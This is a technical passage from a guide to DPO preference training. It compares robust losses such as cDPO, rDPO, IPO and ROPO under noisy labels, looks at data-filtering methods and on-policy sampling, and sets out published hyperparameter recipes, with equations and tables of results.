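$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(\Delta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta\Delta$$

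The sign of the extra term is the opposite of cDPO's, so rDPO rewards a larger margin where cDPO charges for it. On one pair, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\left[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right]$$

Both terms in the brackets are positive, so the gradient never reaches zero. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, its magnitude never falls below $0.125\beta$, a fifth of its initial value. The margin on a consistently labelled pair then grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training, and the loss has no lower bound.

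The correction works by making opposing labels cancel. Suppose one response is always better, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped. With $c=\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, the average push towards the better response, divided by beta, is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\bigl[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+c\bigr]-\varepsilon\bigl[\sigma(\beta\Delta)+c\bigr]=\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

DPO would give the same result with perfect labels. The cancellation happens only when the same pair has several labels, or when the network learns the same thing from similar pairs.

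The table shows the strength of the push on one pair, divided by beta, when beta and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1. A negative value means the push lowers the margin.

| Margin (nats) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

### One setting name for two losses

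Training libraries use the name `label_smoothing` for both cDPO and robust DPO. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the setting applies cDPO, or robust DPO if the loss type is also set to "robust". The current version describes it only for robust DPO and a separate loss called EXO. Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, uses the name for cDPO. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page describes the setting as encoding uncertainty about the labels, which could fit either method.

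The loss at the start of training does not show which loss function is in use, because it is ln 2 for DPO, cDPO and rDPO. A developer can instead pass the loss function a pair with a known margin. In the invented example, with a margin of 17 nats, a beta of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the loss is 0.17 under DPO, 0.34 under cDPO and −0.04 under rDPO. A negative loss rules out cDPO, which cannot fall below about 0.33 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

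### IPO's fixed target

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023. According to *C2-DPO* (2025), their main aim was to stop the KL penalty from vanishing. It vanishes in DPO when labels are certain, because the margin that minimizes the loss is then infinite at every $\beta$. The original IPO loss, $(\Delta-1/(2\beta))^2$, gives the margin $\Delta$ a target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 50 nats at 0.01.

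*C2-DPO* shows that IPO and cDPO can both be read as classification with soft labels. IPO's labels are $\sigma(1/2)$ and $\sigma(-1/2)$, or about 0.62 and 0.38, so its target margin equals that of cDPO with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.38. IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the margin's distance from the target, whereas the cDPO gradient that lowers the margin never exceeds $\varepsilon\beta$, however far the margin has overshot.

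Developers should check how their code scales IPO. The version in the Pythia experiments, $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$, has a target of $1/\beta$, twice the original. Averaging over tokens changes the target much more. According to older TRL documentation, TRL's IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over the tokens of a response, whereas DPO sums them. With averaging, a target of 5 nats is 5 nats per token, or 1,500 nats for a pair of 300-token responses. No reasonable run would reach that, so a developer would need a beta of about 30 to get a target of 5 nats per response.

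The target margin can also vary between pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. It reports results similar to earlier methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

### ROPO

DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks against the label, which is risky if the label is wrong. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reduce that push by adding a second term to the loss:

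$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Bigl[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\alpha\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\Bigr]$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 14 in ROPO's main experiments. When the policy ranks a pair against its label by 50 nats and beta is 0.1, the push divided by beta is 0.27, compared with 0.99 for DPO. ROPO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a pair that is hard for the policy, so the policy also learns more slowly from hard pairs.

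Random flips do not change the minimum of the added term. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, its average is

$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+\eta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)=(1-2\eta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+\eta$$

For any $\eta$ below one half, this falls as the margin grows, just as it would without flips. The added term therefore pushes the margin towards the majority preference without limit. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because it gives softer preferences, which may protect minority views.

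ROPO is also a full training procedure. It alternates between training on this loss and removing the pairs with the highest losses, and it samples new responses for some of the discarded prompts.

### When labels genuinely disagree

Labels can conflict because some are mistakes or because people want different things, and the five losses respond differently. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one response, setting each loss's average gradient to zero gives its best margin. The table uses a beta of 0.1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for cDPO and rDPO, and an $\alpha$ of 14 for ROPO.

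| Labels favouring the response | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 22 | No limit | 5 | No limit |
| 90% | 22 | 15 | No limit | 4 | 48 |
| 75% | 11 | 8.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 1 | 20 |

As the section on beta showed, disagreement limits the margin in DPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that label noise shifts this limit. cDPO lowers the margin further, while rDPO and ROPO raise it because they are built on the assumption that some of the disagreement is labeling error. If the labels are wrong, raising the margin recovers what the policy would have learned from clean data, but if people really disagree, it makes the policy overconfident.

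For rDPO, the limit disappears once $\varepsilon$ reaches the minority's share of the labels, so setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 removes the limit on every pair where at least 70% of people agree. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ in cDPO tightens the limit instead. At 0.5, the target margin is zero and the best policy is the unchanged reference.

These are ideal values for pairs with many labels. A dataset with one label per pair formally belongs in the table's top row, but a network that generalizes between similar pairs will behave as if the dataset belonged in a lower row.

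### The same gap at different divergences

*C2-DPO* concludes that cDPO, like IPO, avoids the vanishing KL penalty. This holds for the margin on the training pairs, but a target margin fixes only the gap between two log-probabilities. In the running example, the reference assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one. Policies that assign (−30, −50), (−45, −65) and (−140, −160) all have a margin of 22 nats, so all three minimize the cDPO loss. The last one makes the chosen response $e^{100}$ times less likely than before training.

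None of these losses constrains KL on the policy's own samples either. Each depends on the policy only through the margin, so, as with DPO, policies with the same margins can have different KLs. A target can still help indirectly, because the pairs stop changing the policy once all their margins reach it. In the Pythia experiments, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO at the same beta.

No one seems to have published measurements of KL at different values of the label smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$. The experiments below report quality but not divergence, so they cannot show whether smoothing keeps a policy closer to the reference or improves its output at a given distance from it.

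### Tests with artificially flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 preference pairs to write positive film reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, then flipped 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored the model's reviews from 0 to 1.

| Training | Mean score after 200 steps | Mean score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
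| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO recovered everything that the flips had cost, while the two losses with a pull back towards a target did worse than DPO. The task suits rDPO unusually well. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the push on each pair stays between $2\beta$ and $3\beta$, so the pairs have nearly equal votes. All of them teach the same lesson, that positive reviews are better, and 6,000 correct votes easily outweigh 4,000 wrong ones. Chat preferences cover many different qualities, with fewer pairs for each. The initial push is also five times DPO's, so some of the gain could come from faster learning.

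According to the theory in the same paper, for a simplified class of policies, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are.

Liang and colleagues ran a broader test with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. For the two chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, GPT-4 compared the output with that of an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, it compared the output with the dataset's chosen summaries. The table gives win rates with 0% and 40% of the labels flipped.

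| Model and method | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% | Alpaca, 0% | Alpaca, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 90.6 | 82.7 | 69.8 | 65.8 | 63.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, IPO | 88.5 | 82.9 | 68.7 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 45.2 |
| Mistral, cDPO | 76.3 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 49.4 |
| Mistral, rDPO | 87.0 | 83.2 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 52.6 |
| Mistral, ROPO | 91.1 | 87.7 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
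| Llama, DPO | 60.5 | 54.0 | 51.1 | 44.7 | 56.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama, IPO | 59.8 | 50.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama, cDPO | 54.0 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama, rDPO | 57.8 | 55.9 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama, ROPO | 68.9 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, though four of the gaps were 3 points or less. With 20% flipped, it did better than DPO in all three Llama comparisons and worse in all three Mistral comparisons. IPO and cDPO helped Llama on Alpaca Comparison and TL;DR but did not clearly help Mistral anywhere.

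ROPO won every comparison, but its lead comes from the whole procedure. In tests of the separate components on Mistral with UltraFeedback, the loss alone changed DPO's win rate by −1.4 points with no added label flips, +1.4 with 20% and +3.7 with 40%. Only the last change is clearly larger than the noise on a benchmark of about 800 prompts. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but in these tests adding it to the loss raised the win rate by at most 1.7 points.

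The TL;DR runs also suggest that wrong labels do more damage as training continues. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three. Llama's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%, whereas without added flips it rose from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second epochs. Early stopping may therefore be a simple defence against label noise, even with the standard loss.

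### Tests with natural labels

Artificial label flips are a poor model of real disagreement because they affect obvious and borderline pairs equally often. *RE-PO* attributes noise in real datasets to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or adversarial labelling. If many annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their errors are in the same direction and more data will not cancel them.

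The "0%" columns above also contain labeling errors. Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong or ambiguous. If 20% were already wrong, flipping 40% of the labels at random would raise the total to 44%, close to the 50% expected from random labeling.

Results conflict on whether rDPO outperforms DPO when no label flips are added to the data. In Liang and colleagues' runs, rDPO scored 0.6 to 3.6 points below DPO in all six comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO did better than DPO on Anthropic-HH, measured by the improvement in win rate over the supervised model.

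| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The value 0.1 came from a search over four values from 0.1 to 0.4, where it gave rDPO the best implicit-reward accuracy. It was then used for cDPO without a separate search. Implicit-reward accuracy is also a weak guide to output quality, as the Pythia experiments showed. Hugging Face's documentation now lists 0.1 as a typical value for rDPO, which gives this one search too much weight.

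On natural labels, cDPO scored below DPO in seven of the eight comparisons across the two studies. The largest of these gaps was 14 points, for Mistral on UltraFeedback, but it is partly due to Liang and colleagues taking the DPO score from the published Zephyr model. With 20% of labels flipped, they trained DPO themselves, and cDPO still scored 23 points lower. A gap that large is consistent with too much smoothing, which makes the target margin too small for the policy to learn much. These comparisons do not vary $\varepsilon$ on its own, so they cannot show at what value smoothing starts to do harm.

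More recent methods try to avoid assuming a single error rate for the whole dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether each pair's label is correct, reversed or a tie. *DPO-PRO* penalizes overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and reports consistently better robustness to noisy preferences.

A developer who tries cDPO can start by comparing runs with $\varepsilon$ at 0, 0.05 and 0.1, keeping beta, the learning rate and the data fixed. Measuring KL and win rate at each checkpoint would show whether a smoothed run produces better output than an ordinary DPO checkpoint at the same divergence, a question these studies leave open.

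## Filtering the preference data

Filtering removes doubtful pairs, whereas the losses in the previous section change how strongly those pairs affect the policy. Fewer pairs usually mean fewer updates, so filtering can reduce realized divergence whichever pairs it removes. A lower KL after filtering therefore does not show that the filter removed the right pairs.

### How different pairs move the policy

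A mislabelled pair pushes the policy towards the worse response, and DPO pushes hardest when the policy ranks the pair against its label.

If a pair is too hard for the model, its margin stays near zero even if its label is correct, so its gradient weight doesn't shrink. With a beta of 0.1, a pair with a margin of zero has about 75 times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 50 nats. If 10% of pairs are stuck at zero and the rest have reached 50 nats, the stuck pairs supply 89% of the total weight and can keep moving the policy long after the other pairs have stopped.

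If the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, DPO can make both less likely and shift probability to responses outside the pair, as discussed in the section on the supervised likelihood term.

Training on chosen responses that the reference model would almost never write can use up a lot of the divergence budget. If the policy learns to give 1% of its probability to such a response, this adds 0.35 nats to the KL when the reference's log-probability for the response is −40, and almost 3 nats when it is −300. Making an improbable rejected response even less likely reduces the loss but barely changes what the policy writes, unless the change carries over to similar responses.

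Removing any pairs also shortens each epoch. A filter that keeps half of UltraFeedback cuts an epoch from about 478 steps to 239, and one that keeps 5% leaves 24. KL usually rises during training, so even a random filter would tend to leave the policy closer to the reference. A fair test therefore compares the filtered data with a random subset of the same size, trained for the same number of steps.

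### Filtered DPO

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, remove pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the policy already writes. Their method, fDPO, needs a reward model, which they train on the same preference pairs. Each epoch has four steps:

1. The policy writes one response to every prompt still in the dataset.
2. The reward model scores this response and the dataset's chosen response.
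3. If the policy's response scores higher, fDPO permanently removes the pair.
4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The filter also removes good pairs, because each check uses a single random response. A chosen response that beats 80% of the policy's outputs has an 80% chance of passing one check but only a 17% chance of passing all eight. The checks also become harder to pass as the policy improves.

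The main test used Pythia 2.8B and the two parts of Anthropic-HH. The researchers mixed the original responses with ones from the supervised model to imitate a dataset of uneven quality. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the supervised model's, averaged over three seeds.

| Share of original responses | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, fDPO | Harmlessness, DPO | Harmlessness, fDPO |
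|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

The filtering did not use GPT-4o, so these gains are not just a better fit to the filter's reward model. In a blind test, two people preferred fDPO in 66% of judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. With only 50 prompts for each, the harmlessness result could be due to chance.

fDPO ran for up to twice as many epochs as DPO but took fewer steps in total. Morimura and colleagues plot reward against training steps for a 1.4B model on AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset. fDPO pulled ahead as training progressed, so stopping sooner does not fully explain its advantage.

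"Filtered Direct Preference Optimization" plots reward against KL only for a 160M-parameter model. fDPO trained on mixed-quality data approached the performance of DPO trained on high-quality data. This is some evidence that the filter improves quality at a given divergence, but the model was very small and its responses had at most 64 tokens.

**Filtering brings the reward model's errors back into training.** If the reward model overrates a poor chosen response, fDPO keeps that pair in every epoch while better pairs drop out. Suppose the reward model always overrates the poor chosen responses in 10 of 100 pairs, and each of the other 90 pairs has an 80% chance of being kept in each epoch. After five epochs, the overrated pairs have grown from 10% to about 25% of the remaining data. Morimura and colleagues measured a similar effect, in which the filter caught a falling share of the pairs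 it should have removed. Removing a pair only when the policy's response outscored the chosen one by a margin made the removals more accurate, but the final model was worse.

### Selecting by reward gap

Other filters use the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The gap can be computed from a reward model's scores or from the implicit rewards, in which case it is $\beta\Delta$. The filter built into β-DPO uses the implicit reward gap.

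There are arguments for preferring pairs with large gaps and for preferring pairs with small ones. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives a bound under which DPO converges faster on pairs with a large gap in both reward and policy probability, if the two gaps agree. Faster convergence could use up the divergence budget sooner, so the result does not establish better quality at a given KL. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs for their "learning potential", which suggests small gaps because the DPO gradient is strongest there. The paper reports better AlpacaEval 2 results than with other selection methods.

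A small gap can mean that the pair is hard, that its label is wrong, or that its two responses are equally good, and only the hard pairs are of much use for training.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests how large the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses should be. With 200 responses sampled per prompt, the best rejected response was one with a reward two standard deviations below the mean, not the one with the lowest reward. If rewards are normally distributed, that is roughly the fifth-worst of the 200. Pairs with small gaps did poorly. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the usual way of constructing pairs. That is a modest gain on a benchmark of about 800 prompts, especially since several possible reward levels for the rejected response were compared.

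*ξ-DPO* (Wu et al., 2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold, but a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. For a Llama 3 dataset with small gaps, a threshold at the 95th percentile worked well, while raising it to the 99.9th made the model repeat itself. For a Mistral dataset with larger gaps, the 99.9th percentile worked better than the 95th.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Once the rejected response is clearly worse than the chosen one, making it even worse adds little. According to the paper, a larger quality gap between the two helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response.

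Many comparisons cannot separate the effect of better chosen responses from the effect of a wider reward gap between chosen and rejected responses. Morimura and colleagues made a high-quality dataset by choosing the best of 16 responses instead of the better of two. For the 1.4B model, this raised the average reward of the chosen responses from −0.24 to 1.22, but it also widened the average gap from 1.24 to 2.22. The same problem arises in Olmo 3, which pairs a 32B model's responses with those of a 0.6B model. To isolate the effect of the gap, a developer could keep the chosen responses fixed and vary only the rejected ones.

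### Selecting by difficulty

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that pairs beyond a model's ability make it worse even when their labels are correct. Their method, Selective DPO, finds these pairs by training on one half of the data and testing on the other:

1. Split the pairs randomly into halves, train a DPO model on each half, and compute its loss on the half it did not see.
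2. Repeat this with two more random splits, which makes six models and gives every pair three loss values.
3. Average the three losses and keep the 50% of pairs with the lowest average.
4. Train the final policy on these pairs, from easiest to hardest.

Training the six extra models on half the data each adds about three epochs to the half epoch for the final policy. The ranking appears stable. Models learned to rank held-out pairs in a similar order across random seeds and training subsets, and the loss predicted that order with a correlation of about 0.93.

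Gao and colleagues tested four models of 7B to 9B parameters on UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, with a beta of 0.01. Training only on the easier pairs improved results for every model on both datasets. The table shows the models' benchmark scores for UltraFeedback.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
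| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

These gains are large but probably exaggerated. The DPO scores are the same ones borrowed for the TR-DPO comparison, whereas Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO themselves. Yuan and colleagues' DPO run on Llama 3 8B nearly matched Selective DPO's length-controlled score. Gao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval prompts to choose the 50% cutoff, though with a different judge. They acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

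Selective DPO trained for half as many steps as a full epoch. Gao and colleagues' comparison does not include a run on a random half of the data, and they do not report KL divergence. On test prompts, Selective DPO had larger implicit-reward margins than DPO and gave higher probabilities to its own responses. These results do not measure KL divergence, but they are reasons not to assume that the shorter run stayed closer to the reference model.

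When Gao and colleagues trained on pairs sorted from easy to hard, quality rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5, the estimated peak came after 64% of the data for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model. They conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. But difficulty and the number of training steps increase together in a sorted run, so the decline could also come from too much training. The 14B model may then have peaked later because larger models resist overoptimization better, as Rafailov and colleagues found with Pythia. A test on Mistral makes this explanation less likely, because changing the learning rate did not delay the decline.

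The evidence that these pairs are hard rather than mislabelled is weaker. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement. Reversing a whole group helps only if more than half its labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would have raised the group's error rate to 70%. Gao and colleagues also describe two of the three pairs with the highest loss as mislabelled.

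**Hard pairs can contain rare skills.** Pairs near the cutoff included long additions and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. On GSM8K, Selective DPO scored lower than DPO for all four models. Mistral's accuracy fell from 40.7% before preference training to 30.4% with DPO and 14.5% with Selective DPO. Part of this drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's accuracy to 28.6%.

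The same problem could affect safety or performance in a less common language. If a behaviour appears in only 1% of pairs and those pairs are hard, a filter can remove nearly every example with little effect on the average chat score.

### Removing pairs with similar responses

*Unintentional Unalignment* offers a filter for pairs whose chosen response is likely to lose probability. It uses the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that a network computes before predicting each token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

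$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same structure as the condition in the section on the supervised likelihood term, but uses embeddings instead of gradients. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset and no extra training.

Suppose $H_w$ has norm 10 and $H_l$ has norm 12. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the score is 10 × 12 × 0.9 − 10² = 8. If the cosine is 0.5, the score is −40. Since the vectors are sums over tokens, a rejected response with more tokens tends to have a higher score. The filtering therefore uses a length-normalized version.

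To test the CHES score, three models of 1B to 8B parameters were trained on groups of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the fall.

The researchers mainly tested the filter on safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most of them, then used DPO to try to make it refuse more. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on the sampled pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%.

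Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusal rates and raised them more than adding a supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares. The main comparison has no random 5% subset to test whether training on less data has the same effect. Fewer updates could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but not a rise.

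The study measures refusals and log-probabilities rather than KL, so it does not show whether filtering kept the policy closer to the reference. The training also included nothing to keep the models helpful. The paper suggests that for general chat, the fall in the chosen responses' probability is often harmless. If so, such a severe filter would discard useful data for little benefit.

### Pairs sampled from the policy

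On-policy pairs contain responses from the model being trained or a recent version of it, while off-policy pairs contain responses from other models, people or much older versions. On-policy pairs can reveal some of the drift that a fixed dataset misses. In the first section's three-response example, a policy that moved nearly all its probability to $y_3$ would soon produce pairs containing $y_3$, which a judge could then label.

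In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples help. In one set of experiments, they trained models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied how often the current policy generated new responses. They compared the runs at the same number of gradient steps.

| What the reward favours | Training data | Effect of fresher samples |
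|---|---|---|
| The shortest possible response | Similar to the reference's output | Faster progress and a better result |
| The shortest possible response | Mostly much shorter than the reference's output | A larger advantage |
| A response of average length | Similar to the reference's output | Little difference |

Fresh samples therefore matter most when the reference model rarely generates the best responses. Older data works about as well if the model already generates them often. In a more realistic test with Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, fresher samples also gave higher rewards under two other algorithms.

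These comparisons do not use DPO, and they plot reward against training steps, not divergence from the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues also report that fresh sampling and losses like DPO's, which lower the probability of rejected responses, have complementary benefits. Tang and colleagues' comparison using the IPO loss, described earlier, is better evidence for a divergence budget because it compares quality at the same KL, where online training usually did better.

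On-policy pairs still need filtering. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, and they harmed training because the model often gave the same kind of answer twice. A developer can sample more responses per prompt and pair ones that clearly differ.

### A fair test of a filter

None of the three filtering methods with detailed results has a full test at equal divergence.

| Filter | KL from the reference | Control for the number of updates | Judge separate from the filter |
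|---|---|---|---|
| fDPO | Plotted for a 160M model | Reward also plotted against steps | Yes, GPT-4o and people |
| Selective DPO | Not reported | No random half of the data | Yes, GPT-4 models |
| CHES | Chosen log-probabilities instead | No random 5% in the main comparison | Yes, a refusal judge that also labelled the pairs |

A developer can run this test with a few additional training runs:

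1. Train on the filtered pairs and on a random subset of the same size. Use the same beta, learning rate schedule and number of steps.
2. Train on all the pairs as well. To match this run's number of steps, repeat the filtered pairs for more epochs, but watch for memorization.
3. Measure KL and win rate at several checkpoints, using a judge from a different model family from the filter's reward model. Compare the runs at similar KL.
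4. Count the removed pairs by task, language and safety category. Restore some pairs in any category that has nearly disappeared, and test that capability separately.

If the filtered and random subsets give the same win rate at the same KL, the filter has only shortened training. The developer could get the same result from an earlier checkpoint or a shorter run, without a reward model or six extra DPO runs.

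## Published recipes and side-by-side comparisons

Developers of released models usually combine several controls, and some publish their settings. A published recipe shows that the combination produced a usable model, but not that each control helped or that the settings would suit another model. Studies that tune several methods on the same model and data give better evidence. They suggest that tuning DPO well often matters more than switching to a newer loss.

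### Recipes from 2023 to 2026

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO spread only after developers had found suitable data and learned that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. DPO's wide adoption began with Zephyr in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues, who developed Zephyr, trained it with a beta of 0.1, but Yuan and colleagues list its beta as 0.01, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

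Three reports on newer model families give more detail: the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers a fully open family led by two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre.

| Model and stage | Beta | Peak learning rate | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat models | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | One epoch, NLL weight of 0.2, termination tokens masked, pairs under 8,192 tokens |
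| LLM-jp-4, 8B and 32B | 0.5, summed log-ratios | $9\times10^{-7}$ | SFT model as reference, pairs up to 64K tokens |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline | 25, length-normalized | $1\times10^{-6}$ | One epoch, best response paired with worst |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, online | 0.1 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | One epoch, 8 new responses per prompt |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | One epoch, 12 new responses per prompt |

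The learning rates for the offline runs differ by only a factor of two, while the betas differ by a factor of 250. Most of the range in beta comes from two different definitions of the log-ratio. None of these settings measures how far a model moved from its reference.

### Why a beta of 25 can be ordinary

Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. Length-normalized DPO, which the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 developers also used, takes their average instead:

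$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this loss, with a beta of 5, because when a pair's responses differ in length, the difference between their summed log-ratios partly reflects length rather than quality.

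If both responses have $L$ tokens, the loss is the same as the standard DPO loss with a beta of $\beta/L$. The table converts three published values.

| Beta in the length-normalized loss | Standard beta at 50 tokens | At 300 tokens | At 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (Apertus 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 5 (Limite 1B) | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 (*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*) | 0.01 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |

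The two betas for Apertus 1.5 70B, 25 and 0.1, are therefore almost equivalent for 300-token responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) and LLM-jp-4 both use a beta of 0.5, but the paper's is 300 times weaker at that length. Logged margins also need converting. With a beta of 0.5, a logged margin of 7 means a gap of 14 nats per token.

No single conversion works when the two responses have different lengths. In the running example, the chosen response has a log-ratio of −5 nats and the rejected one −22, so the standard margin is 17. If both have 300 tokens and beta is 5, the normalized loss is 0.56. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one 400, their per-token averages are −0.1 and −0.055, and the loss rises to 0.81. This is above the starting value of 0.69, so the pair counts as wrongly ranked under the normalized loss, even though it is well separated under standard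 DPO.

Length normalization also changes what beta implies about divergence. When 73% of judges prefer the chosen response, the best gap at a beta of 5 is 0.2 nats per token, which adds up to 60 nats over 300 tokens and 200 nats over 1,000. A budget in nats per response stays the same at every length. Developers who use this loss can therefore expect more total divergence on tasks with long answers than on tasks with short ones.

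Summing has the opposite effect on very long responses. LLM-jp-4's training data can include responses of 30,000 tokens. At that length, a change of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 30 nats. With a beta of 0.5, $\beta\Delta$ is then 15, and the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

An appendix to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* allows a rough test of whether length normalization improves quality. On the original AlpacaEval, length-normalized DPO had slightly lower win rates than standard DPO, with 93.0% versus 94.7% for Mistral-7B, 91.3% versus 91.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 78.4% versus 79.6% for OLMo 7B. The gaps are small enough to be noise, and this benchmark does not correct for length, which may disadvantage the normalized loss. The paper's own version adds a regularizer, which raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

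### Llama 3's supervised term and masked tokens

TeleChat's DPO recipe follows Llama 3's in removing termination tokens from the loss. These tokens end both the chosen and the rejected response, so keeping them in the loss would train the model both to produce them and to avoid them.

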